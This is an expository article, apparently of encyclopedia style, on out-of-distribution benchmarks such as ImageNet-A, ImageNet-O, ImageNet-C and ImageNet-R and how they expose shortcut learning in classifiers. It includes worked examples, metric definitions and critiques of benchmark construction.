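# Out-of-distribution benchmarks for exposing shortcuts in machine learning models

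## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test set misses it

An out-of-distribution benchmark is a fixed, public set of test data that differs in a chosen way from a machine learning model's training data. Researchers use it to find out whether the model learned what they intended or only something that happened to accompany it during training. Much of the work, and most of the vocabulary, comes from research on image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label such as "cow".

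A classifier learns from labelled examples. Its developers usually set aside a random part of these examples before training, then count how many of them the trained classifier labels correctly. These held-out examples are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same source as the training data and were collected in the same way. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs from the training data in some respect, and this difference is called a distribution shift. When data come in groups, such as one per hospital, camera or drawing style, each group is called a domain.

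The standard example of a shortcut is recognising a cow by the green pasture around it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". These photographs are anecdotal evidence, but the paper also reports error rates on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, treating each camera's location as a domain. A classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new locations in the same region.

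Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so in a typical training set grass predicts the label "cow". Grass is a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The animal's shape is a core feature, which correlates with the label in every setting of interest. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature, works on in-distribution (ID) data and fails under some shift.

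### The arithmetic of a misleading background

Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each. In the training set, 95% of the photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. One rule uses only the background. Another uses the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background, with errors when animals are far away or half hidden.

| Photographs where background and label agree | Background rule | Shape rule |
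|---|---|---|
| 95% (the ID test) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

Choosing between the two rules by ID score favors the background rule, which gets 950 of 1,000 ID test photographs right, compared with 900 for the shape rule. The same test set contains evidence against the background rule, which fails on all 50 photographs with the "wrong" background, while the shape rule gets about 45 of them right. But 50 photographs have little effect on an average over 1,000.

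Combining the two cues doesn't help either. If their errors are independent, a camel-shaped animal on grass is still about twice as likely to be a cow as a camel in the training data (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.05 × 0.90). So the rule with the lowest average error follows the background whenever the cues conflict. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), aims to minimize average error on the training data, and learning this rule would fully achieve that aim.

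In this example, the shape rule is imperfect and the background adds information, which could explain why ERM uses the background. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) built a task from handwritten digits in which the core feature completely determines the label. They added a two-valued feature to stand in for background colour, then flipped its correlation with the label at test time. OOD accuracy fell further when the correlation had been stronger in training, so a weak core feature is not the whole explanation.

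Their result also bears on how to define "spurious". *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks and, during deployment, it carries none. This definition fits the 50% row of the table but fits the 5% row poorly, because the background there is still highly informative, with its correlation to the label reversed. It also leaves out the digit task, where ERM uses colour even though it adds nothing to a perfect core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues instead define core features, which they call "invariant", as those used by the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across all the domains that matter, and they call the rest spurious.

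This handles both awkward cases, but someone has to choose which domains matter. If background and label agree at least 93% of the time in every domain on the list, the background rule has the smallest worst-case error, and grass becomes a core feature. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) read 287 papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious". Only 4% used the causal definition a statistician would expect. About 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalizes and 36% to whether it is relevant to the task, with smaller shares for harmfulness and for likeness to human judgment. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects the intent of the developer or user more than any property of the data. That seems right, and it means that anyone who builds a shortcut benchmark has already decided which cues a model ought to use.

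### Shortcut learning as a general account

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that many failures researchers had treated separately are cases of shortcut learning. They sort all possible decision rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also fit an in-distribution test set, and only some of those keep working as intended on out-of-distribution data. Shortcuts are the rules that do well on the in-distribution test set but fail on out-of-distribution data.

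Their toy example is a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when position no longer predicts the label, because it learned to classify by location. It could also have used shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All of these rules fit the data, and no in-distribution test, however large, can show which one the network learned.

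The two rules tie on the ID test in the stars and moons example, whereas the wrong rule scored higher in the cow example. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) emphasize this distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When the training data reward using the spurious feature, a model that gives it up loses ID accuracy (five points in the cow example). If the data merely fail to rule the feature out, a better model with the same ID score may exist, and which one a developer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such choices, in fields including medical imaging and language processing, and found that models with equal ID performance behaved differently on tests built to probe them.

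Experiments in which researchers plant the spurious feature themselves show most clearly how far an ID score can mislead. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to tell men from women in photographs of faces, with hair colour correlated with gender in the training set. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on ID photographs and 28% after the researchers changed that correlation. The six ID scores were within about one percentage point of each other, too close to rank the networks meaningfully, so the mismatch the paper reports between the ID and OOD rankings is weak evidence that ID scores misrank models. Misranking would be a more serious problem, because developers use rankings to choose models.

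Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to opportunities in the data, such as the grass, and to training in which any feature that tells the classes apart is good enough. How easy a feature is to learn depends on the architecture, the training data, the quantity that training minimizes and the method of minimizing it. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over an image. They argue that more data of the same kind rarely helps, since extra pictures of grazing cows also show grass.

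This worry predates deep learning's success. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve popular image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, although most of the collections aimed to sample the visual world broadly. They then trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on the others. The average score fell from 53.4% on the collection a classifier was trained on to 27.5% on the others. Some of that drop reflects difficulty rather than bias, since Caltech-101, the collection with the highest score from its own classifier, was also the easiest for classifiers trained elsewhere. Still, a classifier that ranked near the top on its own collection could rank near the bottom on another.

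### What a benchmark consists of, and its two jobs

Torralba and Efros used existing collections, which differed from each other in many ways at once. Later researchers built test sets for the purpose. Dan Hendrycks led two of the best-known efforts, both in papers that circulated before their final publication in 2021. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. Both start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that had long been the field's standard material for training and testing.

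A standardised OOD benchmark has fixed data, so that everyone tests on the same examples, and a stated shift, so that a low score has a specific meaning. Its metric is usually accuracy on the OOD data, often reported with the generalization gap, which is a model's ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy. In the bottom row of the table, the gap is 90 points for the background rule and zero for the shape rule. A refined metric, effective robustness, counts only the OOD accuracy beyond what is expected from a model's ID accuracy. A benchmark also needs rules about what a model may train on, because "out-of-distribution" describes a relation between a test set and a training set. For example, *Natural Adversarial Examples* states that its companion set, ImageNet-O, is trivial for a model trained on the larger collection its images came from.

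Such a benchmark can reveal shortcuts while developers can still address them, and it can forecast how well a model will perform in use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes benchmarks mainly as forecasts and gives an example where the forecast would fail. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs was relying on chest tubes, which undiagnosed patients don't have because doctors insert them after making the diagnosis.

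A test that is good for exposing a shortcut may be bad for forecasting how well a model will perform in use, as the cow example shows. A test set with 5% agreement is excellent for exposing the background rule. But if the classifier will be used where background and label agree 93% of the time, the background rule will score 93% there and the shape rule 90%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order for that use. Exposing a shortcut requires a shift that strongly disrupts the suspected feature, even if the shift is unrealistic, while forecasting requires a shift like the one the model will face. Geirhos and colleagues' criteria for a good OOD test lean toward exposing shortcuts. They want a clear shift, a well-defined intended answer and a task on which most current models struggle. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model might be happy with a test that most models pass.

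The safety argument for these benchmarks also makes a good case for using them to find where models break, but not for using them to forecast performance. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) names robustness as one of four research problems, along with monitoring, alignment and the wider systems around a model. It focuses on rare events with large consequences. A stop sign may be tilted, half covered, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each such case is rare, but as a group they are not. The paper adds that developers have reasons to make systems partly robust but little reason to prepare them for events outside past experience. It therefore recommends benchmarks with extreme and unusual shifts, preferring "wild" ones that cause large drops in accuracy to "mild" ones. The argument rests on plausibility and on examples, including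 the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. It doesn't provide the evidence a forecast would need, that a model which does better on one wild shift will do better on the next.

### Answering correctly and noticing that something is foreign

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is also used in a neighbouring field, OOD detection, which has a different aim. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates the difference with a driving system trained on sunny scenes. The system should still recognize a car in the snow, which requires OOD generalization. It should decline to classify a deer, which is not among its training classes, and this requires OOD detection. ImageNet-A tests generalization and ImageNet-O tests detection. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* places detection under monitoring, separate from robustness.

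There is little reason to expect out-of-distribution detection to flag the inputs on which a model's shortcut fails. A classifier trained on cows and camels has seen plenty of cows and plenty of sand, so a cow on sand contains nothing new to it, and the background rule returns "camel" without any sign of trouble. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that detectors can miss even unfamiliar classes. Common detectors check whether a classifier is unsure of its label or whether its internal features look unusual, but neither check establishes whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard feature-based detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is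 perfect. The network had not learned the features that separate a dog from a cat because it had never needed them.

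## Collecting the images that models get wrong

Adversarial filtration lets researchers build a test set against shortcuts they haven't identified. They run a trained reference model over a large pool of labelled examples and keep only the ones it gets wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, this removes the examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. By contrast, researchers who collect photographs of cows on beaches must already suspect that models use the background to recognise cows.

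Suppose the reference model uses the background rule from the cow example. Filtration then keeps only the 50 ID photographs with the "wrong" background, without needing any information about grass. On these photographs, the background rule scores zero and the shape rule scores about 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A on this reasoning. They argue that once the images that simple cues can solve are removed, a model needs more robust features to score well.

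### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also left out classes that overlap (such as "honeycomb" and "bee"), that often appear as backgrounds ("valley") or that have changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod").

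Next they downloaded images from iNaturalist, where people post and label pictures of wildlife, and from the photo site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's test set was too small, and filtering it would have left some classes with no images.

The researchers filtered the images with two copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network they chose because it is widely used. Both copies had been trained on all 1,000 classes. The researchers trained one further on the 200 classes, and for the other they ignored the outputs for the remaining 800. Each copy classified ten crops of every image. The researchers removed an image if either copy classified any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence.

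ResNet-50 makes some mistakes much more often than others, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes. To keep such pairs from filling the test set, the researchers limited each type of confusion to 15 images. Graduate students who had memorized the classes then hand-picked images that each clearly showed a single class. The work took several months and produced 7,500 images.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 images from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks removed 89% of these and left 8,925. The cap of 15 images per wrong label cut the number to 1,452, so the networks must have mislabeled dragonflies as at least 97 different things. The students kept 80 images, about one in a thousand of the original set, and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

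The manual step matters because filtration also concentrates labelling errors. If 1% of the downloaded dragonfly images had shown something else, nearly all of them would have passed the filter, since a network that recognizes the real object predicts a different class from the label. These mislabelled images would have made up about 9% of the 8,925 that remained. The students seem to have caught most such cases. Volunteers who checked the finished set for *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) removed only 127 images. Some showed objects from several classes. In others, the volunteers couldn't find the labelled object. For example, an "ambulance" picture had no ambulance in it, and a "cucumber" was a pair of eyeshades.

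### ImageNet-O and its metric

ImageNet-O, the companion set for OOD detection, draws on ImageNet-22K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 standard classes come. Hendrycks and colleagues removed those 1,000 classes, so the remaining images should not have belonged to any class a standard classifier was trained on. They kept images that ResNet-50 still assigned to one of the standard classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 by hand. A Tyrannosaurus is a typical example, since the standard classes include triceratops but not T. rex.

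A detector has to rank these anomalies above ordinary ImageNet pictures. The standard detector ranks images as more anomalous when the classifier has less confidence in its top label. For any cut-off in the ranking, precision is the share of flagged images that are anomalies, and recall is the share of all anomalies that are flagged. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has the same precision at every cut-off, equal to the anomalies' share of all images, which is about 16.67% for 2,000 anomalies and 10,000 ordinary images.

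Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, list anomaly-detection scores of 16.20% for ResNet-50 and 15.44% for AlexNet, a much older network. Scores can fall slightly below chance because the researchers picked anomalies that models classify with high confidence. The best model on their list, the image transformer DeiT-base, reached 24.8%. Changing the detector barely helped. ResNet-50 still scored 16.2% with a detector that also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and a detector with a separate output for confidence scored 14.3%.

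Some images in ImageNet-O contain objects from the 1,000 standard classes, a problem that ImageNet-A mostly avoids. These images aren't anomalies, but the filter tends to select them because ResNet-50 labels them with high confidence. In a random sample of 400 ImageNet-O images, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found such objects in 20.2% of those that could be judged. Some classes in the larger collection overlap with standard ones (a "pickle" is also a "cucumber"), and other images have an object from a standard class in the background.

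As a result, a strong classifier that correctly and confidently recognizes the object is marked down for missing an anomaly, while a weak classifier that overlooks the object gets credit for its uncertainty. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and difficult set of this kind requires checking every image, as they did for the 5,879 images in their replacement, NINCO. ImageNet-O remains in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a valuable benchmark, though it lists NINCO beside it. Because a fifth of ImageNet-O's images are in doubt, I would distrust a lead of two or three points.

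### Scores in 2021

On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, most classifiers get at least 90% right. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues reported the following.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 (same design, more layers) | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152 (a later convolutional design) | 22.4% |
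| DeiT-base | 28.2% |
| Humans (estimate) | about 90% |

Networks that were not used in the filtering did just as badly, with DenseNet-121 scoring 2.16% and VGG-16 scoring 2.63%. This result was not guaranteed, because in language research one model's errors had not reliably carried over even to weaker models. Hendrycks and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses.

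Their attempts to fix those weaknesses mostly failed. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, lowered accuracy, and other ways of varying the training images added a few points at most. In Li and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-50 reached 7.30% accuracy with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K used roughly ten times as much labelled data and added about nine points. Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A did not improve accuracy on the rest. The errors are probably of many kinds, because 6,000 counterexamples should have made some difference if one shared shortcut had caused most of them. The cap of 15 images per confusion would encourage that variety, though 30 images per class is also not much to learn from. Newer architectures helped most, and models trained on web-scale data have since scored far higher.

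Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described what seemed to be going wrong. Classifiers sometimes rely on backgrounds and accompanying objects, associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also rely on color and texture. Some of their concepts have become too broad, so they can predict "tricycle" from circles or "harvestman" from thin radiating lines. Other errors look erratic. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changes between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The researchers did not count how often each kind of error occurs, so their observations establish that shortcuts are present in ImageNet-A but not how much of the low score shortcuts explain.

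### Hard for one model

If the reference model in the cow example uses the shape rule instead, it fails on about 100 of the 1,000 photographs. In about 95 of those, the background still agrees with the label. Filtration keeps only the 100 failures, on which the shape rule scores zero and the background rule scores about 95%. The same procedure on the same pool now produces a test that rewards the shortcut. Filtration selects the reference model's errors, which are informative about shortcuts only to the extent that the model relies on them.

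ResNet-50 uses neither rule in pure form, but using it to filter ImageNet-A did affect results on that test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The curve has a "knee" at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered test sets, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller and later progress was slower. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift, and can produce one that is hard only for existing models.

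Changing the reference model can even reverse a ranking. For *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected images that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, got wrong at every one of 324 zoom settings. CLIP scores 1.86% on this set and ResNet-50 scores 14.74%. On ImageNet-A, which was filtered with ResNet-50, the same paper reports 71.28% for CLIP and 0.21% for ResNet-50. CLIP's lower score on ImageNet-Hard is not good evidence that ResNet-50 is more robust, and any reference model's low score on its own filtered set calls for the same caution. Label noise makes the scores less reliable still, since Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of their labels remain unreliable after several rounds of cleaning.

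### Small objects and bad framing

An image can also be hard because the object is tiny. Li and colleagues had volunteers draw boxes around the objects in ImageNet-A. In about 41% of the images, the object's longer side was at most a quarter of the width of the network's input image. Cropping to the box raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%.

Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object, so they repeated the test with the objects close to their original size and got an accuracy of 16.94%. They attribute these 17 points mainly to removing the background and the other eight to enlarging the object. Size matters more for the smallest objects. Among 868 images where the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture, doubling the resolution of the crop raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

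Even the 17 points don't cleanly measure background shortcuts, because cropping an image removes misleading scenery but also indicates which object to label. A classifier that answers "park bench" for a photo of a lynx sitting on one has correctly identified the wrong object, and it may have no rule linking lynxes to any particular place.

Taesiri and colleagues got much of the same gain without any boxes. Enlarging each image and keeping only its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. It also raised a vision transformer's accuracy to 24.69%, slightly above the 24.1% scored by a transformer that other researchers had trained for robustness. A method can therefore raise accuracy on ImageNet-A substantially by framing the object better, without recognizing unusual objects any better.

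Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from the objects themselves rather than the framing, because they appear in odd poses, partly covered or in strange lighting. When Taesiri and colleagues gave ResNet-50 credit for an image if it classified any of 36 well-chosen crops correctly, it scored 55.68% on ImageNet-A, against 18% for guessing and 94.46% for ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet. Li and colleagues also built a harder set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from crops in which the object has its usual size and ResNet-50 still fails. Two volunteers who had passed a qualifying test scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of these images, while the best network scored 49.57% on the whole set.

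A model can get an image wrong without relying on the background. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) collects images that mislead object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. Replacing the background behind a detected object hardly changed the detector's confidence. The paper attributes the errors to the detector focusing too much on what is inside the object's bounding box.

### Filtering text

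Language researchers used adversarial filtration before anyone collected images with it, but in a milder form. Their filters remove the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest. The best-known algorithm is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense problems.

AFLite first uses a language model fine-tuned on a small part of the data to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the examples and uses each one to predict the labels of the remaining examples. An example's predictability score is the share of predictions for it that are correct. AFLite deletes a batch of the highest-scoring examples, then repeats the training and scoring until too few examples exceed a set threshold or the dataset reaches its target size. The premise is that an example probably contains a giveaway if simple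 classifiers can predict its label so reliably.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tried this on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of the language model RoBERTa fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random subset of the same size lowered its accuracy by only about four points, so the loss of data explains little of the drop.

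SNLI also allows a direct check for a shortcut, because a model that sees only the second sentence cannot be doing the task. Such a model scored 72.0% before filtering and 48.5% after, which is better evidence that filtering removed much of the shortcut than the fall in RoBERTa's overall score. Some of it remains, since 48.5% is still well above the one in three that guessing would give if the labels were balanced. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also discard examples that are just easy. On ImageNet, the same algorithm lowered a strong classifier's accuracy from 84.4% to 63.5%, a much smaller drop than ImageNet-A produces.

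In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), people wrote hard examples instead of searching for them. The researchers gave each writer a passage and a target label and asked for a sentence that would make a model choose a different label. Other people then checked that the writer's label was right. The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model on the new examples after each one.

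Each test example fooled its round's model, so the first round's model, a version of BERT, scores 0% on that round. RoBERTa, trained on the same task data, scores 47.6% on it, although the two models' scores on SNLI are within about a point of each other. Unlike with ImageNet-A, training on such examples helped. Adding the first round's almost 17,000 training examples raised BERT's score on that round's test set from 0% to 44.2%.

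In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of reference model matters by filtering four language datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn. Stronger reference models produced harder sets, but the ranking of the tested models changed from one reference model to another, and models that shared a base with the reference model did especially badly. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are that close together, a few examples can decide the ranking. Human annotators are also more likely to have disagreed about the labels of those examples.

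On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the reference model got stronger. Phang and colleagues offer one explanation that matches the reversed cow example. Weak models rely on simple heuristics, so filtering with a weak reference model keeps the examples that break those heuristics. A strong reference model gets many of these examples right, so the filter removes them.

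## Changing how images look or were taken

Filtration selects images that a model gets wrong, so a low score on ImageNet-A can have many causes. Other benchmarks change a property chosen in advance, such as the image's sharpness, its drawing style or the camera used, and keep the label the same. If accuracy falls, the classifier depended on something that the change disrupted.

These tests are easier to interpret when only one thing about the images changes. Software can add fog to a photograph without changing the rest of the scene, but the fog may not look real. Photographs taken in real fog usually show different streets and cars from those taken in clear weather, so fog may not be the only reason a model does worse on them.

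### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test photographs damaged with software. The software applies 15 corruptions from four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Many of the corruptions imitate problems that real cameras have, such as Gaussian noise in low light or frost when ice crystals coat a lens.

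Researchers may train on other distortions but should not train on these 15, because that would overstate a model's robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained on a few of the corruptions and found them mostly robust only to those few.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the metric compares each model with AlexNet, the network from 2012. For a corruption c, let E(c,1) to E(c,5) be the model's error rates at the five severities and A(c,1) to A(c,5) be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

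CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)],

expressed as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Here is the calculation for ResNet-50 on two of the corruptions, with error rates averaged over the five severities.

| | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | ResNet-50's CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 43.5% | 23.9% | |
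| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | about 71% | 80 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | about 32% | 57 |

If these were the only two corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE would be (80 + 57) / 2 = 68.5. Over all 15 it is 76.7. Because CE is divided by AlexNet's error, removing one percentage point of error lowers the CE by 1.8 for brightness but only by 1.1 for Gaussian noise, so improvements count more on corruptions where AlexNet's error was lower.

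A better classifier will usually have a lower mCE even if corruptions raise its error just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich add a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's result. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by about 47 points and AlexNet's by about 45, for a ratio of 104%. The average over all corruptions is 105%, so they conclude that robustness itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

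That conclusion depends on counting the points of accuracy each model loses, and AlexNet has fewer to lose because its clean accuracy is lower. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls to about a fifth of its clean level, while ResNet-50's falls to nearly two-fifths. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. ResNeXt-50, a later design, is clearer evidence of progress because it has almost the same clean error as ResNet-50 and a relative score of 88.6.

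Averaging over severities can hide differences too. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained networks on handwritten digits that were clean or very slightly noisy, then tested them at ten levels of noise. At level 4, ResNet-50 networks scored 97.4% after ordinary training and 97.8% after training with spectral decoupling. At level 6, they scored 54.8% and 76.5%. Heat maps from a smaller network suggest this may be because ordinary training made it rely on small local details, which noise destroys, while a version that held up better made more use of the digit's overall shape.

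ImageNet-C can therefore expose reliance on fine detail, but it is a poor test for the background rule in the cow example, because adding snow or blur to a photograph of a cow leaves the pasture in place. A severe corruption may also remove information that any classifier would need, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the model relied on a shortcut.

### Paintings, toys and origami

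*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, tests models on image changes that were not made by software. ImageNet's original annotators were instructed to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. ImageNet-R ("R" for renditions) contains the kinds of images they left out: 30,000 paintings, sculptures, cartoons, tattoos, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowdworkers kept the images that showed the intended class, and graduate students checked their selections.

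ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. The paper's main comparisons, from 2020 and 2021, are below.

| Model | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
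| with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 (more layers) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Most of these methods are forms of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. AugMix chains simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colour levels. Style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks.

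The paper introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training photographs by passing them through networks that take in an image and return an image. One was built to compress pictures and another to increase their resolution. As a photograph passes through, DeepAugment damages the network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting picture is distorted but still shows the same object, and the classifier trains on it alongside the original. Networks with random, untrained weights worked about as well, with an error of 57.6%, so the benefit seems to come from the variety of the distortions rather than from anything the networks had learned about images.

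DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points while the error on photographs stayed almost the same, so better classification of photographs can't explain the gain. Because these augmentations distort texture but leave the object recognisable, Hendrycks and colleagues read the result as support for the texture-bias hypothesis that networks trained on ImageNet rely too much on surface texture.

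ImageNet-R is weaker evidence for that reading than it first appears. An embroidered lobster differs from a photographed one in texture, colour and outline, and it probably sits on plain cloth instead of the seabed. A classifier that relied on any of these would lose accuracy. The augmentations don't settle the question, because DeepAugment changes colours and edges as well as texture. The 56-point gap shows that ResNet-50 depends heavily on properties of photographs that renditions lack, but not which properties.

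### One recorded factor at a time

The same paper has two datasets that use information stored with each picture to separate the factors. In StreetView StoreFronts, a classifier has to sort shopfronts cropped from Google StreetView into 20 kinds of business, such as bakery, bank or dentist. All 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico or Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each of four OOD test sets changes the location, year or camera system and keeps the other two fixed.

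ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on pictures that matched the training data. It was 28.6% on pictures from the older camera, 28.3% on pictures from 2018, and 27.7% on pictures from 2017. It was 56.7% on pictures from France.

ResNet-50 had no chance to learn a camera shortcut, because every training picture came from the same camera system and the camera therefore could not predict whether a shop was a bakery. The test shows that the features ResNet-50 did learn still work on the older camera's pictures, although it covers just one pair of cameras. To find out whether a classifier would exploit the camera, researchers need training data in which the camera correlates with the label.

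The French result is hard to interpret because changing the country changes many things in a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in architecture and storefront design, and the language on the signs would normally change too. The year and camera were held fixed, so they can't explain the 29.5-point rise, but the result doesn't identify which feature failed. There is also no classifier trained on French shops for comparison, so some of the rise could come from French businesses being harder to tell apart.

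The augmentations that had worked on renditions did little on the StreetView data. AugMix lowered the error on French images to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. The researchers could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentation methods on it.

DeepFashion Remixed applies the same design to clothing. Its 48,000 training pictures share one setting for each of four factors: how much of the picture the garment fills, how much of the garment is hidden, the viewpoint and the camera's zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one factor. A picture can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision. For each of 13 garment types, the classifier ranks the pictures by its confidence that they contain that type, and the score is higher when the pictures that do contain it come first. A perfect score is 100.

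ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on pictures like its training data and averaged 55.1 over the eight changes. Its score fell to 39.4 on small garments and 41.2 on heavily hidden ones. Both changes remove information about the garment itself, so the score could fall even if the model used no shortcut.

The drop to 51.5 for garments with little or nothing hidden is more puzzling, because those should be easier to recognise than the partly hidden ones in the training set. Perhaps the network had learned features that suit partly hidden clothes. The metric may also explain the drop, since average precision depends on how common each garment type is, and sorting pictures by how much is hidden can change the mix of garments. The zoom results are similarly odd, with scores of 48.7 for medium zoom and 73.3 for large.

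Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images to imitate hidden objects, barely helped even on heavily hidden garments, raising the score from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which has no obvious connection with the problem, raised it to 43.2.

### Staging the photographs

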